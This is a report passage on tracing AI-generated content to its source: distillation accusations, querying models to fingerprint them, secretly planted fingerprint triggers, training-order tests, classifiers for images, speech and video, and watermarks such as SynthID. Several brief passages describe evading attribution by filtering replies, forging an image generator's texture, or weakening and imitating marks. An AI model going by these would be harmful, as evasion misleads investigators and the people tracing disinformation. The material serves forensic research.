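The most specific claims about distillation come from companies that say their models were copied. Desai and colleagues recount that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of distilling Claude, and later accused Zhipu and Alibaba too. Anthropic dated a Moonshot campaign to between May and July 2026, and K3 came out in July. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, after what Anthropic described as 17 days of distilling Opus 4.8 during June and July. US agencies said in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 and that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled both Claude models and GPT-5. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His testimony is an admission by the developer, while the other claims come from a competitor or a government.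 Desai and colleagues cite no replies from the Chinese companies.

These claims rest on labs' account records, which can show that somebody collected a great many replies but not what that person trained with them. The style tests measure how a finished model writes and can't establish how it came to write that way. Where the two kinds of evidence agree, as they do for K3 and GLM-5.3, distillation is the most plausible explanation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation and makes two of the detectors, but Google's Argon and the word counts gave the same result.

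In other cases, attribution results do not match claims about distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7, yet Fable 5.2 attributed 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. Alibaba may have used Claude to teach skills such as coding without passing on its prose style, or may have used it for other models in the range instead. A distinct style therefore does not rule out distillation. Jang and colleagues also found that further training on other material can remove an earlier teacher's trace so thoroughly that the methods they tested cannot recover it. They warn that failing to detect a teacher does not show that it wasn't used.

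A close resemblance to GPT also doesn't prove wrongdoing by a model's developer. The model can pick up GPT's habits indirectly, by training on the output of another model that learned from GPT. The developer can also use GPT's replies openly, as the makers of the research model OLMo 2 did with replies from GPT-4o. Rawat and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own findings on disputed cases. Alibaba's QwQ-32B came out two months after DeepSeek-R1, and their method ranked R1 clearly first among its possible teachers. They call this a preliminary exploration because the candidates may have learned from one another.

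How the resemblance arose hardly matters when tracing a single text. If a detector labels the text "Claude", that narrows the source to Claude and the other models that now write like it, which in late 2026 include at least Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. An accurate finding would list all of them as possible sources. Anthropic could then search its own records for the text, which would help distinguish Claude from the others.

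## Identifying a model by questioning it

If a website runs a chatbot, or an account answers messages automatically, an investigator can send it prompts and study the replies. Researchers call this fingerprinting, and they use it to test whether a service is running model X or a model derived from X, for example by fine-tuning. Linking the service to a particular article or post takes further evidence.

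### Eight prompts and forty-two models

Asking a chatbot which model it is seldom works. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that few models can name themselves and hardly any can give their version. Microsoft's Phi-3 mini answered that it was GPT-4, and several other models gave OpenAI names, usually because their developers had trained them on OpenAI models' output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation.

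LLMmap identifies a model by sending it eight prompts. Pasquini and colleagues selected them from about fifty, looking for a combination whose replies differ between models but stay stable when a model's hidden instructions change. The candidates included questions about the model itself, such as "Who created you?", sentences that mix languages, and harmful requests, which models refuse in different words. A wrong answer is still useful if the model gives it consistently. A small neural network then matches the eight replies to a model.

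The researchers tested LLMmap on 42 model versions, using system prompts and settings that were not in its training data. It identified the right version 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% with three, compared with 2.4% for random guessing. Its accuracy was lowest on Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with Smaug, a fine-tuned variant from another company.

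A second version stores a numerical signature for each model, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 81% of the time for models left out of its training. An extra check for models with no stored signature was right about 82% of the time.

A service's operator can make its model harder to identify by filtering replies. When the researchers replaced every reply that contained a model's name or a refusal, identification accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of prompts restored most of the accuracy, and even everyday requests worked if the investigator sent enough of them.

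### Comparing two sets of replies

An investigator who already suspects a particular open-weight model can run a trusted copy and compare its replies with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by sending both the same prompts and counting the positions at which two replies agree. The distance between the two sets is

average agreement within the first set + average agreement within the second − 2 × average agreement between the sets.

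Suppose two replies from the trusted copy agree at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service agree at 14, and a reply from each agree at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8, whereas the distance between two sets from the same model would average zero. To see whether a distance of 8 could be due to chance, the investigator shuffles the replies between the sets many times and counts how often the distance is at least 8.

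With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time in the median case, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time when the model had made a single pass through 1,000 training texts. In a comparison of 13 models, it detected every substitution of one model for another except within the Llama family, where it detected about 75%.

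Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test is very sensitive, which limits its use for tracing. A compressed Llama, a fine-tuned Llama and an unrelated model can all fail it, so a service that fails may still be using Llama. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test that needs only one reply per prompt from the service. It compares that reply with about 100 from a local copy of the suspected model, but it also requires the local copy's token probabilities.

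*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) applies similar statistics to a set of code samples whose source the investigator cannot query. Its tool, Anubis, needs about 2,000 samples and the suspect model's probabilities. It groups the samples by how probable they are under the suspect model, then checks whether fresh samples from that model fall into the groups in the same proportions. A second check compares the samples within each group.

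Anubis estimates whether a suspected model produced most of a set of samples or very little of it. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 when the high and low shares differed by at least 70 percentage points. The tested models (DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGemma and Stable-Code) came from three different developers, so the result doesn't show whether Anubis could distinguish a model from a fine-tuned variant of it.

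### Matching a fine-tuned model to its parent

Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, collected ten fine-tuned models, each made from a different base model. They trained one classifier per base model to recognise its replies, ran the fine-tuned models' replies through all ten classifiers, and combined the classifiers' results by voting to identify each model's base. The best version matched eight of the ten correctly, where guessing would match one on average, and needed only the ability to query the models.

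Its two misses were variants of GPT2-XL and DistilGPT2, which belong to the same family, so close relatives caused the errors here as well. More prompts did not reliably help. Classifiers trained only on general prompts matched six of the ten models with 2,000 prompts and four with 10,000, though with so few models the difference could be chance.

Later tests are larger, and their results are less encouraging. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LeaFBench, a collection of 149 models and services built from seven base models by fine-tuning, merging, distillation, and changes such as new system prompts. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used LeaFBench to compare methods for deciding whether one model derives from another.

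| Method | Access to the suspect | AUROC | Derived models caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| REEF | Internal representations | 0.896 | 63% |
| SetPrint | Replies | 0.776 | 40% |
| Model equality testing | Replies | 0.661 | 33% |
| LLMmap | Replies | 0.632 | 25% |

SetPrint, the researchers' own method, measures how a model's replies change when a prompt contains typing errors. It uses four coding prompts and four garbled versions of each, and collects ten replies to every prompt, for 200 replies in all. For each garbled prompt, it calculates how the average meaning of the replies shifts, then checks whether the suspect and the possible parent shift in the same direction. When the researchers shuffled the shifts so that they no longer matched by prompt, AUROC fell to 0.494, about chance level.

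LLMmap's low score shows that a model's descendants are much harder to recognise than the model itself. In another test, from *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only 5 of 22 derived models and among the top three for 11. According to *Stemma* (2026), a useful signature has to survive adaptation and still be specific to the source. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that resemblance can fail to be specific, since independent models trained on similar data sometimes behave more alike than a parent and its own descendant.

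### Fingerprints that developers plant

A developer can train a secret response into a model before release, so that identifying it later doesn't depend on resemblance. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained each of 11 models to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The prompts were made of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens. Fingerprinting a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute.

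The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions and conversations, producing 51 variants. They recovered every fingerprint when they had access to the variants' weights. Using prompts alone, they recovered 32% to 48%, except for one model at about 77%. Rewriting the secret prompts as a dialogue raised this to between 75% and 100% in a smaller test with 12 variants. Even four correct answers out of ten would be strong evidence of a match, because an unrelated model would almost never answer "hedgehog" to any of the prompts.

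An operator can easily block prompts that look like gibberish, and a fingerprint is of little further use once the developer has revealed it to prove a case. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore planted as many as 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant loss of performance. Each pairs a secret prompt in ordinary English with a one-token answer that is sensible but uncommon, drawn from the three tokens ranked just below the model's most likely choices. After fine-tuning on a standard set of instructions, the model still gave 77% of the secret answers with 1,024 fingerprints planted, and more than 60% with 8,192.

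Another model is more likely to match a fingerprint by accident when the expected answer is plausible, so the owner has to test many fingerprints. Under Nasery and colleagues' bound, an unrelated model could match six of ten fingerprints up to 24% of the time, but the chance of matching 60 of 100 is less than one in a million.

With enough fingerprints, a developer can also give each customer a copy with a different set of them and identify which copy leaked. Customers might compare copies and suppress any answer that differs. Nasery and colleagues counter this by planting each fingerprint in about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random, so that colluding customers' copies still share some. In simulations with 2,048 copies, this method nearly always identified at least one of three colluding customers when it used more than 2,048 fingerprints in total.

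Planting a fingerprint works only if the developer does it before release, so it cannot identify the millions of models already released without one. A model distilled from a fingerprinted one would probably not inherit the fingerprint, because its training text would be unlikely to contain the secret prompts.

### Linking a text to a training run

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that a model can be traced through the order of its training data, without anyone planting a marker. Language models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the probabilities an unrelated model gives to the examples should not correlate with one developer's order. A significant correlation is therefore evidence that a suspect model descends from that developer's model.

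The tests covered more than 40 fine-tuned variants of Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training records, and used between 100,000 and 5 million tokens of queries per model. In all but six cases, the p-value (the probability of so strong a correlation if the suspect model had nothing to do with the training run) was at most about one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their general ability.

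The same idea can work on text alone, when there is no service to query. One version tests whether the text shares more eight-token sequences with later batches of the model's training data than with earlier ones. It needs a very large amount of text. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.30, which is not significant, and with 1.28 million it was 0.025. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest using it to estimate how much of a platform's text comes from one model.

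The other version needs far less text but much more computation. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under these near-identical copies. For very small models, 320 tokens, or about 240 words, were enough to bring the p-value below 0.001. For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, each copy repeated 50 billion tokens of training, about 1% of the original total. There, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

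An investigator who flagged every account with a p-value below 0.0014 would wrongly flag one or two of every 1,000 unconnected accounts, and would miss about half of the accounts that used the model. Fine-tuning weakens the test further. In the experiments with very small models, the test stopped working once the fine-tuning data reached 1% of the original number of training documents. Only someone with the training record can run either version, and few developers publish theirs. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that developers disclose the order of only part of the record, such as the Wikipedia articles.

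### From a suspect service to a particular text

Suppose an anonymous article appears on several fake local-news sites, one of which has a chatbot. The chatbot's answers to LLMmap's prompts suggest that it runs Llama 3 70B or a model derived from it. Police later seize the site's server and find a fine-tuned Llama model, along with the instructions the site's operator used to generate articles.

The seizure removes two of the main obstacles to attribution by giving the investigator a single candidate model and a likely prompt. The weights can also confirm the model's parent, but simply measuring the distance between the two models' weights is unreliable. Xu and colleagues found that one fine-tuned variant of Llama 2 was further from its parent than several unrelated models were. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) proposes comparing the structure of the weight matrices instead, using overall magnitudes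 to separate families and directions to separate close relatives.

The investigator can then compute the article's log-likelihood under the seized model, using the recovered instructions, and compare it with the original Llama's. A clearly higher value under the seized model would be strong evidence against the original Llama as the source, but another variant might fit better still. The operator may also have changed models since publishing the article, so the server's file dates and logs also matter.

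When the same article appears on a forum with no known operator, the investigator has nothing to send prompts to, so neither this kind of questioning nor planted fingerprints can help. The investigator could question every public model and compare its replies with the article, but that is attribution from a list again, and the list would leave out any variant that someone runs privately.

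## Experiments with images, audio and video

An image posted on the same forum would give the investigator more evidence than text. Text consists of standard characters, so a language model's fingerprint can only be in its choice of words and layout. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains over three million colour values, and a generator can shift most of them slightly without anyone noticing.

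Most current image generators first produce a small, compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A second network, the decoder, then enlarges it to full size, a step called upsampling. In Stable Diffusion XL, the latent for a 1,024-pixel-wide image is a grid 128 cells wide, so each cell corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The decoder applies the same learned weights at every position, which leaves faint, regular patterns across the image. These patterns resemble the sensor noise that identifies an individual camera, but they appear in images from every copy of the model.

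Research on these patterns goes back to 2019, when generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, were still common. *DNA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Francesco Marra and colleagues with showing that upsampling left traces in the images' frequencies. Ning Yu and colleagues then used such traces to identify the generator that made an image.

### A small network that reads patches

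Raw-Patch Attribution, a classifier by Livne and colleagues, cuts an image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A network with 5.9 million parameters, small by current standards, scores every candidate generator on each square. The method picks the generator with the highest average score across all the squares.

The researchers trained the method on 750 images per generator. On DRAGON, a collection of images that 25 generators made from the same captions, it identified the correct generator 98.9% of the time, compared with 62.0% for the best earlier method they tested. On OpenFake, a collection of images from the internet made by 27 generators with unknown settings, it was correct 95.0% of the time. About 85% of the errors in both tests were confusions between generators in the same family or between adjacent early versions of Stable Diffusion.

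Accuracy on DRAGON was 91.9% with a single square of the image and 98.2% with sixteen, so a cropped image can still be good evidence. Small squares also worked better than whole images in a test with a tenth of the training data, where accuracy was 98.6% with 64-pixel squares and 51.7% for a version that took in the entire image at once.

To check what the classifier responds to, Livne and colleagues took the finest detail from one generator's images and added it to real photographs, images by other generators and plain grey fields. As they made the added detail stronger, the classifier increasingly attributed the images to that generator. This is good evidence that the fingerprint lies in fine texture. It also suggests that someone could make a model appear to be the source of an image it didn't produce by copying the model's texture onto that image. The researchers did not test the classifier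 against deliberate attempts to deceive it.

Compression and blurring remove fine texture first, so the researchers trained a second version on images that they had compressed as JPEGs, blurred or resized. It scored 98.0% on clean images. Its accuracy fell gradually as the damage increased and was lowest under heavy blur. This version had learned to use coarser patterns. When the researchers filtered out the finer half of the detail, it was still right 83.3% of the time, while the original version fell to 13.8%. They applied only one kind of damage at a time, whereas an image that has passed through several apps may have been resized, cropped and compressed more than once.

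### Ten generators missing from the list

Livne and colleagues simulated an incomplete list of generators by training the classifier on 17 of the 27 OpenFake generators and testing it on all 27. They did this for five random selections of 17 generators. The classifier labels an image "unknown" when its confidence falls below a threshold, which they set to accept 95% of images from the known generators.

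| Generator left out of training | Images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| GPT Image 1 | 77% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% |
| Juggernaut (fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion XL) | 18% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Across all the tests, the classifier rejected an average of about 52% of the images from generators missing from its list and attributed the rest to a generator on the list. If 50 of an investigator's 100 images came from unlisted generators, the classifier would name a source for about 24 of them and for about 48 of the other 50, so at least a third of its attributions would be false.

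Fine-tuned variants are the hardest group to reject because developers normally leave the decoder unchanged during fine-tuning, so a variant's images carry most of its parent's pixel pattern. Variants are much easier to tell apart when they are all on the list. About ten of the DRAGON generators share one decoder, yet the classifier was right 98.9% of the time on that dataset. Fine-tuning evidently leaves its own trace, but a classifier needs examples to learn it.

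The presence of a related model among the known generators doesn't explain every failure. Midjourney 7 was among them when Midjourney 6 was left out, but DALL·E 3 and Grok 2 have no obvious close relative in the collection. DALL·E 3 images still formed a distinct group when the researchers sorted images from ten left-out generators by similarity, without labels. An investigator with many images from one unknown source might therefore notice that they belong together even if the classifier attributes each of them to the wrong generator.

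Livne and colleagues added ten generators to a classifier trained on 17 by refitting only its last layer, which took about two minutes. The classifier then recognised 85.1% of images from the ten new generators and 90.3% of images from all 27, while accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. This method requires sample images from each new generator. Anyone can produce them with a public generator, but there may be none to collect from a variant that someone runs privately.

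### Naming the family first, then the model

Wang and colleagues use the shared decoder as a first clue to an image's source. Their method, DNA, covers 24 open-weight models in six families. Each family has its own autoencoder, made up of the decoder and an encoder that compresses images.

In the first stage, the method passes the image through each family's autoencoder twice and measures how much each pass changes it. If the image came from that family, both passes change it by similar, small amounts. If it didn't, the first pass changes it much more than the second, because the first pulls the image towards what that autoencoder normally produces. The method assigns the image to a family only if exactly one of the six fits, and otherwise labels it "unknown".

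The second stage resembles the likelihood rule for text. Image generators of this kind learn to remove noise from a latent, so the method adds noise to the image's latent and has each model in the family predict that noise. It adjusts for some models being better predictors in general, then picks the model with the smallest error. Each model also needs a prompt, and because the original is missing, DNA uses a caption written by another AI model. Among the five versions of Stable Diffusion 1, this stage was right 95.1% of the time with captions, 97.2% with the real prompts and 65.5% with no prompt. Not knowing the prompt is a serious obstacle in likelihood tests on text, but it lowers accuracy only slightly here because an image shows much of what its prompt asked for.

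Over both stages, DNA identified the exact model for 89.1% of images. It also rejected 93.7% of images from unknown sources, half of them real photographs and half from three generators outside the six families. Those generators have decoders unlike any of the listed models', which makes them easier to reject than a new fine-tuned variant. The second stage has no "unknown" option, so once DNA accepts the family, it will attribute an unlisted variant to a listed model in that family.

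DNA needs the models' weights, so it can't test closed generators such as Midjourney. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 2 images from 96.4% to 9.2%, mainly because the first stage stopped recognising the family. Adding a step that restores compressed images raised accuracy to 75.4%. Wang and colleagues then uploaded 100 of these images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again. With the restoration step, DNA was right for 92% of the images from Telegram, 84% from Facebook and 55% from WeChat, compared with 20%, 55% and 6% without it.

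### Using unlabelled images from the internet

Companies often need to know only whether an image came from their own model. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate DALL·E 3 images from all other images, using 200 DALL·E 3 images and about as many from three other generators. The classifier did well on those three generators but worse on Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL.

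They then added unlabelled images, treating them all as "not DALL·E 3" even though some were. To limit the harm from these wrong labels, they capped the classifier's average error on the labelled images at twice its earlier level. Average precision, which would be about 0.5 for guessing here and 1 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.903 to 0.928 on the three difficult generators.

The gain is modest, and the test was easier than the problem it represents. The researchers' unlabelled collection, which they assembled from 14 sources, included the same three difficult generators. The result therefore shows that unlabelled examples of a generator help, but it provides little evidence about generators absent from the collection. Thieu and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that its DALL·E 3 detector wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 10% of images from other AI models.

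### Synthetic speech

Many speech generators use an acoustic model to plan the sound and a vocoder to turn the plan into a waveform, much as a decoder turns a latent into pixels. Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, trained a classifier to compare four-second clips with stored examples from each system. For 38 of the 44 families on its list, the classifier relied mainly on frequencies above 3,000 hertz. Traditional phone lines carry little sound above about 3,400 hertz, so a recorded call could lose much of that evidence.

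On English speech, the classifier identified the exact system out of 54 with 88.1% accuracy. Merging systems that differed only in size or training data left 44 families and raised accuracy to 99.7%. A version chosen for its ability to recognise unknown systems rejected an average of 69% of clips from 11 unseen families. It rejected only 2.4% of clips from the system Veena and attributed 99.7% of them to Orpheus, a known system built on the same Llama language model. In *HISPASpoof* (2025), a Spanish-language test, classifiers often mistook an unseen system, XTTS-v1, for its successor XTTS-v2.

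Speech classifiers can also confuse a system with the voice it uses. Negroni and colleagues' classifier, trained only on English, averaged 60.5% over 38 other languages. Many of the errors came from four families of speech systems whose English training clips all used the same speaker. Without those families, the average over the remaining 34 languages was 89.1%.

Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Unknown*, report better results from a larger speech model trained on 4.5 million hours of audio. Their classifier identified the source among 120 systems with 98.2% accuracy, which rose to 99.8% when they merged versions into 110 architectures. They also tested whether it could reject clips from ten unseen systems. When set to reject 95% of these clips, it wrongly rejected 2.0% of clips from known architectures, or 9.6% when versions were kept separate. They set the threshold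 using ten other unseen systems, and an investigator could do something similar by holding back some known systems. They did not test everyday recordings or deliberate disguise.

Both classifiers need sample clips from each system, but the method in *Towards Zero-Shot Attribution of Synthetic Speech via Audio-Text Contrastive Retrieval* (2026) needs only a written description of each candidate. It picks the description closest to the clip. Against 298 candidates, its mean reciprocal rank was 58.4%. On this measure, a clip scores 1 if the right system is ranked first, ½ if second, ⅓ if third and so on, and a random ordering would average about 2%. The method did less well on systems that were not in its training data.

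### Video

The way a video changes from frame to frame is also evidence of its source. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on this evidence to tell whether a video was real or which of 19 generators made it. After first learning to separate real from generated video, the model scored 95.0% with source labels for only 0.5% of the training data, compared with 97.4% for a version trained with all the labels. Results varied by generator, and even the version trained with all the labels recognised only 60% of videos by OpenAI's Sora.

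When trained on eight generators and tested on 11 others, the model still separated real from generated video 99.2% of the time. The evidence that it can identify an unseen source is much weaker. After the model was trained on ten generators, plots of its internal representations showed several unseen generators as separate clusters. This suggests that it could learn to flag new sources, but the plots don't show how often it would be wrong.

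*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no training. It compares a video with stored examples from each source and chooses the closest match. With eight generators and real footage as the possible sources, the method was right 32.8% of the time with one example per source, 68.0% with ten and 84.6% with a hundred. With a hundred examples, common video compression lowered accuracy to between 71% and 73%, and cropping away half of the frame lowered it to 68%. The method's most worrying weakness is that, even with a hundred examples per source, it matched about 40% of real videos to a generator.

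### What a longer list costs in each medium

Several of these teams tested the same method with a shorter and a longer list, which shows how much each addition costs.

| Medium and study | Shorter list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, Neamtu and colleagues | 110 architectures: 99.8% | 120 systems: 98.2% |
| Speech, Negroni and colleagues | 44 families: 99.7% | 54 systems: 88.1% |
| Video, Kundu and colleagues | 14 developers and real footage: 97.8% | 19 generators and real footage: 95.0% |
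| Images, Wang and colleagues | Two versions of Stable Diffusion 1: 98.5% | Five versions: 95.1% |
| Text, Antoun and colleagues | 12 families: F1 of 0.37 | 44 models: F1 of 0.18 |

When the two speech lists grew by only ten entries each, the share of errors rose about sevenfold in one study and 34-fold in the other. The added systems were closely related to ones already on the list. Adding more than a hundred unrelated speech systems raised the share of errors far less.

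Closely related models are harder to tell apart by their text than by their images. Wang and colleagues' method told two versions of Stable Diffusion 1 apart 98.5% of the time on average, while the text classifiers by Modarres and colleagues reached 61% for two sizes of Llama 3.1. The comparison somewhat favors images, because Wang and colleagues had the models' weights and undamaged files. Text has the advantage that copying and pasting preserves every character, whereas an image or video can lose part of its fingerprint each time a platform compresses it.

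Longer lists of candidates can also take more computing time. Livne and colleagues' classifier scores all candidates in one pass, so a list of 10,000 would take less than 2% longer than a list of one. But the second stage of DNA has to run every model in the family, which took between 1 and 87 seconds per image, depending on the family. Likelihood tests on text also take longer as the list grows.

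## Watermarks and signed records added by developers

A long list of candidates matters much less when developers mark what their models produce. The investigator looks for a signal tied to a secret key instead of inferring the source from style, texture or probabilities. Attribution then means finding which source's marker is present, as Pang and colleagues put it. Two near-copies of one model that write identically can carry different keys, which makes them as easy to tell apart as two unrelated models.

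### Favoured words

Many text watermarks derive from a scheme that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model writes each token, software applies a hash function to the previous token, producing a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token. The software uses that number to shuffle the vocabulary and split it into a "green" list and a "red" list. In the simplest version, the model may choose only green tokens. This damages predictable text, because the model might be unable to write "Obama" after "Barack".

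The practical version adds a constant to the score of every green token before the software converts scores into probabilities. A constant of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. A red token with a probability of 99.9% drops only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore mainly affects the text where several tokens are plausible.

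*Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) describes the keyed version, in which the software hashes a secret key together with the previous tokens, so nobody without the key can work out which tokens are green. Checking a text requires the key and the hash function but not the model. Li Chen and Kim describe a related scheme in an Effective Altruism Forum post and say that a regulator with the key could check thousands of documents on an ordinary laptop.

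The test counts green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the key will pick them at the rate set by the size of the green list, written γ. For *T* tokens, of which *G* are green,

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

The result, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the green-token count exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. The count expected by chance is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, or 7.07, so z is 4.24. The probability of a count at least this high by chance is about 1 in 90,000 by the bell-curve approximation and about 1 in 75,000 by an exact calculation.

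Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4. In their test, a small model continued news articles for 200 tokens with a constant of 2. The average text had 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% passed the threshold. Most failures were predictable texts, typically passages the model had memorised from human writing. The detector should also count each repeated pair of tokens only once. A pair always gets the same colour, so a human article that repeats "Barack Obama" thirty times could otherwise look watermarked.

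When about four in five tokens are green, the watermark separates a model from an unmarked copy of itself by roughly 0.05 nats per token. Fewer than 90 tokens are enough to tell the two apart with an error of at most 1%. By the same formula, telling apart two models whose natural writing differs by 0.0002 nats per token takes 23,000 tokens.

### Trying a thousand keys

An investigator with no particular suspect has to try every key. If 1,000 providers each have one, the chance that a human-written text of 200 tokens reaches 130 green tokens under at least one key is

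1 − (1 − 1/90,000)^1,000 ≈ 1.1%.

With a thousand candidate models, a threshold of 130 green tokens in 200 keeps the chance of any false match at about 1%. If each of the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face had its own key, dozens of keys would match by chance at that threshold. Raising it to 141 brings the chance of any false match back to about 1%. A typical marked text in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test had about 160 green tokens and would pass either threshold. Closely related models among the candidates don't require a higher threshold, because their keys are unrelated.

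The calculation covers only accidental errors. People can also weaken or imitate a mark on purpose, so neither its presence nor its absence is enough on its own to prove whether a particular model produced the content.

### Marks in the random draw

The green-list method changes the model's probabilities. Another family of methods, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, changes only how the software makes the random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) places Claude's watermark in this family. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. When Claude could write either "overcast" or "grey", the software normally uses a random number to choose. With the watermark, the key and the last few words determine that number, so anyone with the key can recalculate it later.

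As Raschka explains, the key and the recent words give each candidate token a score, and the sampler tends to choose tokens with favourable scores. In a simple scheme, scores run from 0 to 1, and when two tokens are equally likely, the one with the higher score is chosen. Either token is equally likely to have the higher score, so a reader notices nothing odd. But the chosen tokens' scores average 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text from another source. Over 200 such choices, an average of 0.67 is eight standard deviations above chance. If only 20 of the 200 tokens involved such a choice, the average would be 0.517, less than one standard deviation above chance.

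Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that a watermark "can only hide in freedom the model already has". Facts, sums and code leave little freedom in word choice. Anthropic gives the example of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". When Claude corrects the grammar of someone's essay, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. A match therefore shows that Claude was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it. It also doesn't identify the version of Claude, such as Opus 5.5, and the mark contains no information about the user.

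OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the published results, which show that detection improves with length. On psychology texts, with a target of 1% false positives, the detector caught roughly four in five marked passages of 200 tokens and 95% of those of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught a larger share at 200 tokens with a far stricter threshold, but their mark distorts word choice and their model was small and old.

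A 1% false-positive rate is suitable for checking text against one provider. But if twenty providers each ran a detector at that rate, an unmarked human text would match at least one of them 18% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would have to limit false matches to one in 2,000 unmarked texts, and would therefore miss more marked texts. Outsiders could not do this calculation for Claude as of August 2026 because Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates (The Next Web, 2026).

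Text marking is also recent and incomplete. Radvand and colleagues cite an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. OpenAI and Anthropic both began marking text in response to EU law. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a phased approach. By default, OpenAI marks only eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers have to switch the mark on. Anthropic marks text worldwide. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists support in its own products for most models back to Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but not for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Unmarked text could therefore still have come from either company's models.

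### SynthID in images, audio and video

Google DeepMind's other SynthID marks are in wider use. The signal is in the pixels of images and video and in the frequencies of audio, so it stays with the content when someone takes a screenshot or saves the file again. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that the count of images and videos had passed 180 billion by October.

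Rijo also gives results from a DeepMind paper on SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies. After the most damaging alteration the researchers tried, SynthID-O's detector still found the mark in 99.72% of marked images, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37%. Google has published no comparable rates for the public detector, a website that Kohli (2026) announced in October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*.

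That website recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) says that Apple will follow. For images, the detector reports only whether a mark is present. A positive result means that a model using SynthID probably made or edited the file, but the model could belong to any of several companies. The older checkers can narrow this down. Google's Gemini app responds only to marks from Google's own tools, and OpenAI's site only to marks from OpenAI's, so if only one of them detects a mark, that company is the likely source.

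When the detector finds no watermark, the file may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID or from a time before the model's developer adopted it, or heavy editing may have destroyed the signal. According to the portal's guidance, the detector very rarely reports a watermark in a file that never had one. The portal's terms ban automated bulk checks, so an investigator with ten thousand images from one campaign can check only a sample.

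### What a signed record contains

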